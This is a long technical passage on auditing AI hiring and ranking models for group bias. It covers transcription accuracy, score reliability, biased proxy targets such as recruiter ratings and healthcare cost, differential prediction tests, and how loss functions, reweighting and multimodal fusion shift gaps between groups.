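The auditor should start with the tools that compute the features, running them on a random sample of recordings from each group and comparing the results with careful human work. For speech, the comparison is with human transcripts. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) supports using them as the standard. In that study, the accuracy of Apple's Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, but the accuracy of five expert human transcribers did not.

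Human transcribers can also be biased. Nachesa and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners found the same English recording less intelligible when they saw a South Asian face instead of a white one. Transcribers should therefore work from the audio alone, without seeing the automatic transcript.

The auditor needs human coders for facial expressions and gestures. Booth and colleagues recommend training raters to a common standard, using a diverse panel, monitoring agreement and removing poor raters. Their advice is about the ratings a model learns to imitate, but it applies equally well to coding facial expressions.

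An auditor should report each group's error rate with a margin of error, calculated by resampling people instead of sentences, because one person's sentences tend to share the same errors. Counting inserted words separately also helps. Word error rate weights all mistakes equally, so writing "medication" for "medicine" counts as much as writing "celebration" for "medicine". The auditor should therefore also compare the features computed from human transcripts with those computed from automatic ones.

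To see whether transcription errors affect the scores, the auditor can run the human transcripts through the existing ranking model. If one group's scores rise much more than the others', the errors were putting that group at a disadvantage. Retraining on human transcripts, as Hickman and colleagues did, would test a new model instead of the existing one.

The next check is reliability. Ideally, some applicants from each group would answer two equivalent sets of questions, and the auditor would correlate their two scores. A cheaper method splits the existing interview in half, scores the halves separately and converts their correlation *h* into an estimate for the whole interview:

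r = 2h / (1 + h)

A correlation of 0.67 between halves implies a reliability of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.33 implies 0.5. If 50 people in each group answer both full sets of questions, those two reliabilities would differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so a study of this size could detect the gap.

Reliability does not detect errors that repeat. If software makes the same mistake with a deaf speaker's answers each time, the two scores may agree closely and both be wrong. The correlation between the two scores will also be lower in a group whose members are very similar in ability, even if the instrument measures them just as precisely. The auditor can allow for this by reporting the typical size of the error, which is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − r), where r is the correlation.

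To test for missing context, the auditor has to collect it for a sample of people with known outcomes, for example by asking about unpaid experience or the reasons for a gap in employment. The auditor then trains the same model with and without the new information and compares the two versions' errors on people held back for testing. If the errors shrink mostly for one group, the original features left out something important about that group.

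A null result is harder to interpret. If the target is ratings by recruiters who, like the model, saw a career gap but not the reason for it, those ratings will penalise carers, and knowing the reason will do little to help predict the ratings. An auditor should therefore use job performance as the outcome where possible.

### When added context reveals the group

Context can itself reveal group membership. In the career-gap example, women make up 75% of people with a gap but 83% of those who were caring for a child, so a probe would find more information about sex in the features after the employer added the reason for the gap.

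Whether that does harm depends largely on the target. If the target is actual performance, the model learns that carers do as well as people without a gap, and raises their scores. If the target is recruiters' ratings and the recruiters marked down mothers, the model can use the reason for the gap to reproduce the penalty more precisely. To prevent this in their experiment with biographies, Peña and colleagues had to mask words including "children" and "family".

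An employer can often keep the part of the context that predicts performance and discard the rest. In the example, only dismissal for poor work predicts performance, so a single feature for it could replace both the gap and its reason, as long as the model doesn't also receive the employment dates. Carers would then look the same as people who had worked without a break, and the features would reveal less about sex than the unexplained gap did.

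The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars employers from asking about disability before a conditional job offer, as the ACLU notes in its announcement about Criteria. Asking every applicant to explain a gap could lead some to disclose a disability. An auditor can instead collect the reasons from volunteers in a separate study that recruiters cannot access. The study would show whether the missing context matters, but the employer would still need a lawful way to collect it from real applicants.

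## Auditing the target: what the score was trained to imitate

A proxy target, such as recruiters' ratings, may differ systematically from the quality the employer cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls this label bias.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that introduced label bias and under-representation into several datasets. Label bias harmed fairness considerably more. The size of that difference depends on how much of each fault was introduced, so it may not hold for a given employer's records.

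### What the common targets stand for

Employers mostly train on whatever they already record. Each of these targets can differ between two groups of equal ability:

| Target | What it is meant to stand for | How it can differ for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Past shortlisting | Suitability for an interview | Recruiters held one group to a higher standard |
| Interview ratings | Skills shown in the interview | Raters reacted to accent, age or appearance |
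| Performance reviews | Quality of work | Managers rated the same work lower |
| Tenure | Commitment, or fit with the job | Harassment drove some people out |
| Recruiter clicks | A recruiter's interest in a profile | Recruiters clicked on names and photos they preferred, or on whoever an older ranking had put at the top |

Performance reviews can be biased, though they seem the safest of these targets because they come from people who have seen the work. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary company that trains a model to predict review scores from résumés, then runs standard fairness checks on held-out data. The paper cites research showing that real reviews are less informative about some groups and also skewed downward for them.

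An employer can also affect the outcome it later treats as evidence of ability. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank setting interest rates, where a borrower charged more is less likely to repay. In the same way, a sales manager who gives the best territories to men will record higher sales for men. The sales figures may be accurate and still be a poor measure of who sells well.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

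The clearest measurement of a proxy target's effects comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme is for people with complex medical needs, but the software predicts next year's medical costs, without using race as an input.

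The researchers had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The score understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' need.

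The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
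| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in predictive performance, so a developer comparing them on accuracy alone would have had little warning of this effect.

The paper's summary gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation rather than a change of label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

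The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The two teams kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost. This cut the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues had a second measure, a count of diagnosed conditions, that was much closer to what the programme was for. Employers rarely have such a measure. Diagnoses also depend on access to doctors, so the count could understate Black patients' needs. But measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, which makes the count easier to trust.

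### Why a biased model can pass an accuracy test

Many fairness tests compare a model's errors between groups, counting as an error any prediction that differs from the label. If the label already penalises a group, a model that copies it perfectly makes no errors for anyone. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people who could do the job, but past raters overlooked 20 of those in group B:

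| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Labelled suitable | 50 | 30 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 30 |
| Errors measured against the label | 0 | 0 |
| Able applicants rejected | 0 | 20 |

Measured against the labels, the model's error rate is zero in both groups, although it rejects 40% of the able applicants in group B. A better model that selected all 50 able applicants in each group would do worse on this test, because 20 of its selections in group B would count as mistakes. Its false-positive rate would be 29% in group B (20 of the 70 people labelled unsuitable) and zero in group A.

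Selection rates do reveal the difference (the impact ratio is 0.60), because calculating them doesn't require the label. For the same reason, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports that requiring equal selection rates is robust to biased assessments of who is qualified. Fawkes and colleagues likewise found this requirement less fragile than measures that depend on the recorded outcome. An auditor still can't tell the cause from the ratio alone, as FairCVtest illustrated.

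Published audits sometimes rely on the label in this way. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that process video, asks models how likely the people in 2,000 clips are to get a job interview. It subtracts online workers' ratings to control for the "inherent quality" of each presentation. If the workers marked down one group, a model that marks it down by the same amount will appear unbiased. Singhania and colleagues found only small differences in their interview model's errors by race and gender, but they also measured those errors against human ratings.

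An auditor can at least work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a result. Fawkes and colleagues do this by setting a limit on the share of wrong labels:

P(recorded label ≠ true outcome) ≤ δ

Fawkes and colleagues then calculate the smallest and largest possible values of the fairness measure for increasing values of δ. In the table above, only 10% of the labels are wrong, yet they hide a gap of 40 percentage points in the share of able applicants selected. On a widely used income dataset, Fawkes and colleagues allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing. In the worst case, a model trained to equalise error rates then had the largest gap possible.

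These are bounds, so the true gap could be much smaller. Assumptions about who mislabelled whom can narrow them, but unrealistic assumptions give false reassurance. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few as possible. To find out whether the labels are biased, an auditor needs evidence that did not come from the same judgements, such as a work test marked by people who don't know whose work it is.

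### What agreement between raters can and cannot establish

Raters can agree because they share a prejudice. Booth and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that if trained, diverse raters agree, group differences in their combined ratings reflect true differences rather than bias.

Singhania and colleagues chose their raters with unusual care. They recruited people of several ethnicities who had worked in recruitment, training or organisational psychology, and removed those whose scores correlated below 0.5 with the others' or differed too much on average. At least five people rated each video. Filtering raters by agreement removes someone with an unusual prejudice, but if most of the panel shares a prejudice, it may remove the people who don't.

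Even professional recruiters may agree only modestly. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, recorded 646 Americans interviewing for an imaginary management traineeship. Five recruiters rated the interviews, at least two per applicant. Reliability for overall performance was 0.379 when differences in strictness counted as error, and 0.575 when they did not. These figures imply that slightly more than half of the rating error came from some recruiters being stricter than others.

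Averaging two or three ratings per applicant won't remove the effect of recruiter strictness when different recruiters rate different applicants. An applicant rated by two strict recruiters still gets a lower label. If recruiters are assigned at random, this mostly adds noise, but if the strict ones handle most of the applicants from one region or language group, it biases the labels against that group.

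Asking raters to compare two people avoids the problem of differing strictness, since a strict and a lenient rater can still prefer the same person. *RecruitView* (2025), another interview dataset, uses comparisons by clinical psychologists for this reason. But comparisons don't remove a rater's preference for one group, and *RecruitView* leaves a full analysis by subgroup to future work.

### Evidence that appearance affects ratings

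*To Trust, or Not to Trust* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) tested whether traits unrelated to the job could predict interview ratings. The same five raters rated all 1,887 recorded answers from about 250 people, and they agreed fairly well. Two other people then coded each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and facial marks, along with the room and the wall behind them.

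A random forest trained only on these codes predicted whether an answer was rated above average, with an F1 score of 0.742. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. A neural network using the words, sound and video scored 0.727, and labelling every answer above average would score 0.675.

The test had a serious weakness that makes this evidence of bias weaker than it looks. The researchers split the data by answer instead of by person, and each person had the same codes for all eight answers. The model could therefore match answers to people in the training data and predict their usual ratings. Logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each trait and is less able to memorise individuals, scored only 0.572. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for new interviewees and don't establish that appearance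 caused the ratings.

Larger studies have used ChaLearn First Impressions, a collection of 10,000 YouTube clips that last about 15 seconds each. Online workers looked at pairs of clips and chose whom they would rather invite to a job interview. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020), in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, analysed about 323,000 of these choices:

| Speakers compared | Chosen by the worker | Higher score after conversion |
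|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 51.8% and 48.2% | 53.6% and 44.7% |
| White and African American | 53.0% and 47.0% | 56.8% and 41.4% |
| Asian and African American | 53.3% and 46.7% | 60.9% and 37.2% |

The last column doesn't add up to 100% because some clips had equal scores. Models train on these scores, which the dataset's makers calculated from the choices with this formula:

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

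Here *a* and *b* are the clips' scores. Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that the conversion may magnify bias, but some of the widening would occur even with a perfect conversion. If workers prefer clip A 52% of the time, *a* is slightly larger than *b*, so A counts as the higher-scoring clip every time. The wider gap still matters to an auditor because a ranking puts A above B however small the difference.

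The average gaps between groups are small. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) gives correlations with the interview score of 0.069 for being female and −0.068 for being African American, each accounting for less than half a percent of the variance. But averages can hide larger effects that run in opposite directions. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) summarises earlier research in which people preferred to invite younger women and older men. Jacques Junior and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern among white speakers, as well as a preference for people whom software rated more attractive. An auditor who checks age and gender separately could miss the combined effect of the two.

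None of these studies shows how much of the difference is bias, because the speakers said different things and some may have spoken better. The clips are also not job interviews, so they are better evidence of how people form first impressions than of how trained recruiters rate a full set of answers.

### Comparing rankings under different targets

The experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues is easy to copy. The auditor trains the same model on each available target, keeping the applicants, features and loss fixed, and compares who reaches the shortlist. If the applicants differed between targets, a comparison between interview ratings and tenure would also reflect the difference between everyone interviewed and the few who were hired.

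Even before training a model, the auditor can compare the targets themselves. Zhang and colleagues collected personality questionnaires from their participants as well as ratings from trained observers. The observers rated some traits twice, once from general interview questions and once from a question designed to bring out the trait. The table gives the approximate share of variance associated with gender, after allowing for age, education and ethnicity:

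| Trait | Self-report | Observers, general questions | Observers, question aimed at the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Agreeableness | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Honesty-humility | 1.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

A model trained on observers' ratings of conscientiousness would learn a gender difference that is almost absent from the self-report questionnaires. Observers may have relied on stereotypes, or men and women may have judged themselves by different standards. The comparison shows that the choice of target matters, but not which target is better. The agreeableness ratings suggest that asking a more specific question can reduce the gender difference.

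Two targets can agree because their raters share a bias, so agreement alone is not enough reason to choose one. In the same study, observers' personality ratings explained about 18 to 27% of the variance in the recruiters' ratings, compared with 3 to 11% for self-reports. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the observers' ratings are valid. But the observers and recruiters watched recordings of the same people, so some of the agreement may come from shared reactions to a face or an accent.

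*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that needs little data to choose between outcomes. With 1,024 patients from the health-cost dataset, it could identify the outcome that produced the least bias. Like any such comparison, it can only choose among recorded outcomes. If all of an employer's targets come from the same managers, those targets may agree closely and share the same bias.

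### Checking scores against a later outcome

Psychologists test for differential prediction, meaning that the same score goes with different later results in different groups. Booth and colleagues mention this as a way to evaluate a label but do not carry it out. The auditor fits a regression:

Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + error

The auditor can fit the regression Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G), where Y is a later and better measure of performance, such as the result of a work test six months after hiring, S is the model's score, and G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for group A. If b₃ is close to zero and b₂ is 5, people in group B later do 5 points better on average than people in group A with the same score, so the score underrates them. If b₃ is not zero, the gap depends on the score, and the auditor should report it at the employer's cut-off.

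The same regression can use the original ratings in place of S. If the ratings underrate group B by about as much as the model's scores do, the bias was probably already in the target.

The test fails if the later outcome is biased against the same group. Suppose the score underrates group B by 5 points. If managers also mark the group down by 5 points in performance reviews, b₂ will be zero. If they mark it down by 8, b₂ will be −3 and the score will seem to favour group B. Singhania and colleagues checked their scores against interview outcomes at three companies and found correlations from 0.12 to 0.52. This is evidence that the scores predict interviewers' decisions, but those interviewers could share the raters' preferences. The researchers planned to test the scores against job performance later.

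Random error in the score causes a less obvious problem when the groups differ in average ability. If *r* is the score's reliability within each group, an unbiased score will still produce:

b₂ = (1 − r) × (mean ability of group B − mean ability of group A)

With a reliability of 0.8 and a group B average half a standard deviation lower, b₂ is −0.1 standard deviations, so an unbiased score seems to overrate group B slightly. This artefact could also hide a real bias of the same size against group B.

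Employers also have later outcomes only for the people they hired, who are usually few. With 100 hires in each group, the standard error of b₂ is around 0.14 standard deviations of the outcome, so the auditor could not distinguish a gap smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations from chance. Finding "no significant difference" in a sample this small is weak evidence that the target is sound.

### Changing the person and keeping the answer

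To test raters directly, an auditor can show them the same answer from apparently different people. Actors can read one script, or software can put different faces on one recording, as in the lip-synced videos used to test transcription. Leong and colleagues suggest avatars that copy an interviewee's expressions without showing the interviewee. The auditor randomly assigns each rater to only one version of an answer. Because the words stay the same, a consistent difference in ratings must come from what changed.

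The auditor needs about 400 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ten recruiters who each rate 40 videos would provide less information than 400 recruiters who each rate one, because ratings from the same recruiter tend to be similar.

Raters who guess the purpose may rate more fairly than usual, and an artificial face may put them off for reasons unrelated to race or gender. The recruiters who supplied the original labels may also have left. Most importantly, the test can't detect bias in what the raters look for. If a rating guide for leadership gives points for describing a management job, it will disadvantage a group whose members rarely got such jobs. Every version of the answer contains the same work history, so the ratings could match perfectly even if the guide is biased.

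### When the employer has to keep a flawed target

If no better target is available, an employer can still reduce the damage by choosing the inputs carefully. Adding a feature normally helps a model predict its target, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it can worsen predictions of the true outcome. When the added feature has a linear effect in the model, this happens if the feature correlates in opposite directions with the target and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other features.

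Suppose an employer is ranking its sales staff for promotion, and the target is next year's sales. Two people sold the same amount last year, one in a rich territory and one in a poor one. The person in the poor territory is probably the better salesperson, but the one in the rich territory will probably sell more next year if both stay where they are. A model that is given each person's territory will therefore predict sales better but rank the two people in the wrong order.

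Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this effect in a synthetic version of the health-cost data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model identified more patients with at least three chronic conditions, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

To know which inputs to leave out, the employer needs some information about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a small group, even one too small to train a model on. An employer could give a few hundred randomly chosen applicants a realistic work test and have people mark it without knowing who took it. Because the sample would include applicants the employer would normally reject, the auditor could also use it to check the existing scores for differential prediction.

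## Auditing the loss: what minimising average error does to each group

Two models trained on the same records, features and target can rank applicants differently if they use different loss functions. The loss function determines how much of a penalty in the ratings carries over to the scores, and how large the model's errors are for a small group.

### How a loss passes on a biased label

Suppose recruiters rate applicants on merit but mark down everyone in group B by a fixed amount δ. The target is then:

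T = m(x) − δG + noise

Here m(x) is the merit of people with features x, and G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. The model receives x but not G, so the most it can learn about a person's group is P(B|x), the share of people with features x who belong to group B.

The model has to give one score to everyone with the same features. If the loss is the squared error, (O − T)², the best score is the average of their targets:

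O(x) = m(x) − δ · P(B|x)

If the loss is the absolute error, |O − T|, raising the score slightly brings it closer to every target above it and further from every target below it. These effects balance when half the targets lie on each side, so the best score is the median. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) also gives the mean as the best forecast under squared error and the median as the best under absolute error.

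When the ratings contain little noise, the targets form two clusters, one at m(x) and the other at m(x) − δ. The median falls in or near the larger cluster. The table shows how much the model takes off a score when δ is 0.10:

| P(B\|x) | Squared error | Absolute error, noise of 0.01 | Absolute error, noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
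| 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.045 |

The noise figures are standard deviations. With little noise, absolute error applies nearly the full penalty when P(B|x) is 0.55 and almost none when it is 0.45. When the noise is as large as the penalty, which is plausible for real ratings, the two losses give almost the same result.

The penalty depends on the candidate's features, so it also applies to some people whom the recruiters did not mark down. If group B is women, a man whose application resembles those of women, with a P(B|x) of 0.9, loses 0.09 under squared error. A woman with a P(B|x) of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

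The choice of loss matters most when the features only weakly indicate an applicant's group, for example after an employer has removed most of the group information from them. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and P(B|x) is 0.55 for half the applications and 0.45 for the rest. Squared error then produces an average gap of 0.001 between the groups. Absolute error with almost no noise produces a gap of 0.01, ten times as large.

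Absolute error can also favour group B. If group B is a small minority and P(B|x) never reaches one half, a model trained with absolute error on low-noise ratings will leave out most of the penalty. Neither loss is fairer in general, and correcting the target removes the penalty under both.

### Why an average neglects small groups

A loss can also disadvantage a group when every label is accurate. The average loss weights each group by its share of the records:

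average loss = share of A × loss for A + share of B × loss for B

Suppose that people who give short interview answers deserve an average rating of 50 in group A and 70 in group B, where concise answers are customary. Nine in ten of the short answers come from group A, and the model cannot tell the groups apart. Squared error is lowest when the model gives every short answer a score of 52, which overrates group A by 2 points on average and underrates group B by 18.

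Giving the two groups equal total weight moves the score to 60, which is off by 10 points for each group. The average squared error from these mismatches rises from 36 to 100, so an employer who compared the two models on overall accuracy would reject the reweighted one. A feature that distinguished the two kinds of short answer would help both groups, so the problem is partly in the features.

Training on equal numbers of people from each group does not guarantee equal treatment. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups have different features, the same estimation error in a shared model can reduce accuracy more for one group than for the other. A small drop in overall accuracy can therefore hide a larger change in how errors are distributed between the groups.

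Retraining can make the neglect worse. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a classifier whose users were more likely to leave when it made mistakes about them. The two groups of users began with 1,000 people each, and the classifier's accuracy was high and similar for both. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the larger group, so more people left the smaller one. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group remained in the data.

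An employer could create a similar loop without anyone choosing to leave. If a model scores a group inaccurately and few of its members get hired, the next training set will contain few outcomes for that group.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. In the short-answer example, it would produce a score of 60. This version requires the training data to record each person's group.

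Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version that does not. It minimises the average of:

[max(0, loss − η)]²

Records with a loss below the threshold η get no weight in training, and those with the largest losses get the most. In the simulation, this weighting kept accuracy at about 80% in both groups, while ordinary training performed poorly on the minority group in most runs after about 300 rounds.

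They also tested it on software that suggests the next word as people type. They assigned 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in either African-American or standard American English, using differently trained versions of the software. They then used the workers' answers to simulate what would happen over time. For the African-American English group, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the software from 0.7 to 0.85. The other group's figures fell only slightly.

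Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as admissions, and hiring is much like these. The people with the highest losses may not belong to any group that has suffered discrimination. Some may have wrong labels, which the model would then try harder to fit.

Biased labels cause a more serious problem for any method that gives the disadvantaged group more weight. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and recruiters mark its members down by 0.10. Half of group B and a tenth of group A mention a hobby unrelated to merit.

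| Squared error with | Taken off people with the hobby | Taken off everyone else | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record weighted equally | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.019 |

The second model fits group B's ratings better, and those ratings contain the penalty, so an employer who reweights to help the group would widen the gap by more than half. Employers therefore need to check the target before changing the weights.

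If the target is sound, several weightings are worth trying. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared BADR, which searches for the group weights that minimise a chosen measure of unfairness, with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling, fitting one group only and worst-group training. BADR improved fairness on all the measures tested, which suggests that protecting the group with the highest loss is not always the best way to reduce a particular gap.

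### Scores that shrink towards the mean

When the features give little information about an applicant, the prediction that minimises squared error is close to the average for similar people. A model trained this way therefore gives scores that vary less than the ratings do.

Suppose the ratings average 50 in one group and 52 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 within each, so Cohen's *d* is 0.2. If the features correlate at 0.5 with the ratings within each group, the best predictions have a standard deviation of 5 within each group. If the features also reveal the group, the average predictions are still 2 points apart, so *d* doubles to 0.4. If the groups are the same size and the top tenth is selected, the impact ratio falls from 0.70 using the ratings to 0.49 using the predictions, although the ratings are accurate and the predictions are right on average for each group.

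Shrinking every score by the same proportion would change neither *d* nor the ranking. The gap widens because the predictions lose much of the difference between individuals and keep the difference between groups. As a rough guide:

*d* in the predictions ≈ *d* in the ratings / correlation between predictions and ratings

This can be checked against the interview study of 511 students. Booth and colleagues compared men's and women's scores on seven traits, using both the annotators' ratings and the model's predictions. The table leaves out agreeableness, which the model could barely predict. A negative *d* means that women scored higher, and the fourth column gives the results of the rough formula.

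| Trait | Correlation | *d* in ratings | *d* expected | *d* in predictions | Impact ratio, ratings | Impact ratio, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.43 | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Openness | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Extraversion | 0.47 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
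| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | −0.34 | −1.03 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The gender gap, measured in standard deviations (*d*), widened for every trait. For hireability, shrinkage could account for a change from −0.11 to about −0.26. The remaining increase of 0.11 is only slightly more than the standard error of *d* in a sample of this size, so it may be chance. For conscientiousness and emotional stability, *d* grew by less than the formula predicts, probably because the features only partly captured the gender difference in the ratings.

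Booth and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of the predictions contributed to the larger *d*. Even if it did, the wider gap would not be just an artefact, because the shortlist changed too. When the top tenth were shortlisted on hireability, the impact ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.70, to men's disadvantage. That ratio is imprecise because there were only about 50 places.

The ratings cannot explain why the gap widened, because the widening is measured against them. That leaves the features and the loss, which act together here. The features contain too little about each person, so the loss pushes the model's predictions toward averages. Auditors should report the gap in points alongside *d*. A larger *d* with the same gap in points as in the ratings means the model has lost individual differences. If the gap in points has grown, shrinkage is not the explanation.

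### Fusion and the easiest modality

In a multimodal model, the fusion method determines what the loss applies to. Early fusion joins the features from all modalities and trains one model on them. Late fusion trains a separate model on each modality and combines their scores.

Swati and colleagues compared the two on FairCVdb, the dataset with planted bias. They trained models once on the unbiased labels and again on labels that penalised women. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between men's and women's scores, and the mean absolute error against the labels used.

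| Source of the scores | Divergence, unbiased labels | Error | Divergence, penalised labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 0.005 | – | 0.262 | – |
| CV fields only | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.073 |
| Biography only | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Photo only | 0.012 | 0.100 | 1.842 | 0.104 |
| Early fusion | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.261 | 0.032 |
| Late fusion | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.481 | 0.090 |

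Swati and colleagues conclude that early fusion is generally more accurate and fairer. On the penalised labels, though, a low error means the model has copied the penalty well, and early fusion reproduced the gap between men and women almost exactly. It is fairer than late fusion only in that it did not widen the gap.

The photo model explains much of late fusion's result. Photos in this dataset contain no information about merit, so a model trained only on photos and the unbiased labels gave nearly everyone a score between 0.39 and 0.44. When trained on the penalised labels instead, it could do little more than give men one score and women another. Averaging these scores with the others adds a gender gap and reduces the differences between individuals, much as shrinkage does.

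Early fusion's advantage may not hold generally. When the labels penalised one ethnic group and favoured another, their average divergence was 0.526. Early fusion reduced this to 0.174 and late fusion to 0.206, so the methods differed little. Swati and colleagues report only one figure per set-up, so it is unclear how much of any difference came from chance in training.

Early fusion can neglect a modality. Training changes each weight according to how much the change would reduce the loss. If the CV fields predict the target easily, learning from them soon removes most of the error, leaving little to drive learning from the recordings. This can hurt a small group whose abilities show mainly in the recordings. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this interaction in medical models, where different modalities may favour different groups during training. Its method adjusts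 the size and direction of the weight changes for both modalities and groups.

Some models also learn embeddings that agree across modalities before using them to predict a target. Cheong and colleagues argue that this can discard information found in only one modality and amplify bias. In an interview model, for example, it could weaken a signal found only in the candidate's words. Their alternative objective improved fairness on health datasets without reducing accuracy.

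*FAIR_XAI* (2026), another health study, used a dataset of interviews about depression and found that the fusion strategy strongly affected measured bias, and that adding sound and video diluted bias from the text. In the late-fusion result in FairCVdb, by contrast, the added photo model was the most biased part.

To find a neglected modality, an auditor can train a separate model on each modality and measure its accuracy for each group. Suppose a model trained only on recordings predicts group B's ratings well, but shuffling the recordings hardly changes group B's scores in the full model. Either the other inputs already supply the same information, or the full model learned too little from the recordings. Retraining it with more weight on the recordings would help distinguish these explanations.

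### Losses that compare applicants

Squared and absolute error are pointwise losses, which measure each applicant's error separately. Employers mostly care about the order of applicants, so some ranking models train on comparisons instead. In the formulas below, *s* is a model's score, *q* is the share of attention an applicant would receive according to the target, and *p* is the share according to the model.

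| Type | What it compares | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One applicant's score with the target | (sᵢ − Tᵢ)² |
| Pairwise | Two applicants, where the target puts *i* above *j* | log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) |
| Listwise | All applicants for a job at once | −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ) |

Like asking raters to compare two people, a pairwise loss cancels out differences in strictness between recruiters, provided the same recruiter rated both applicants in each pair. It does not remove a penalty against one group.

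The formula in the table also uses only the order of the targets. A penalty of 0.01 that puts a man just ahead of an equally qualified woman counts as much as a penalty of 0.19 if no other rating falls in between. The difference between their scores may then be a poor guide to the size of the penalty, which matters if the employer invites everyone above a fixed score.

Small groups also have little influence on how the model orders their own members. Ninety applicants from group A and 10 from group B form 4,950 possible pairs, of which only 45, or 0.9%, compare two members of group B. The model can therefore order group B poorly with little effect on its average error across pairs, even if it ranks the two groups fairly against each other. An auditor should check the accuracy of the order within each group as well as between groups.

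Listwise losses often give the top places more weight. This is useful when only a few candidates will be shortlisted, but if biased ratings have already kept group B out of the top places, errors in its members' scores will add little to the loss. Like pointwise losses, these formulas treat a prejudiced low rating the same as a deserved one.

### Whether training is a source of bias at all

Booth and colleagues attribute bias to stages before the model when the model stays fixed after training. They make an exception for models that keep learning after an employer starts using them, because past errors can then influence later predictions.

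In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its data. She argues that some design choices are better than others and that changing them can be easier than repairing a dataset. Resampling or reweighting data requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having complete labels for them and their proxies.

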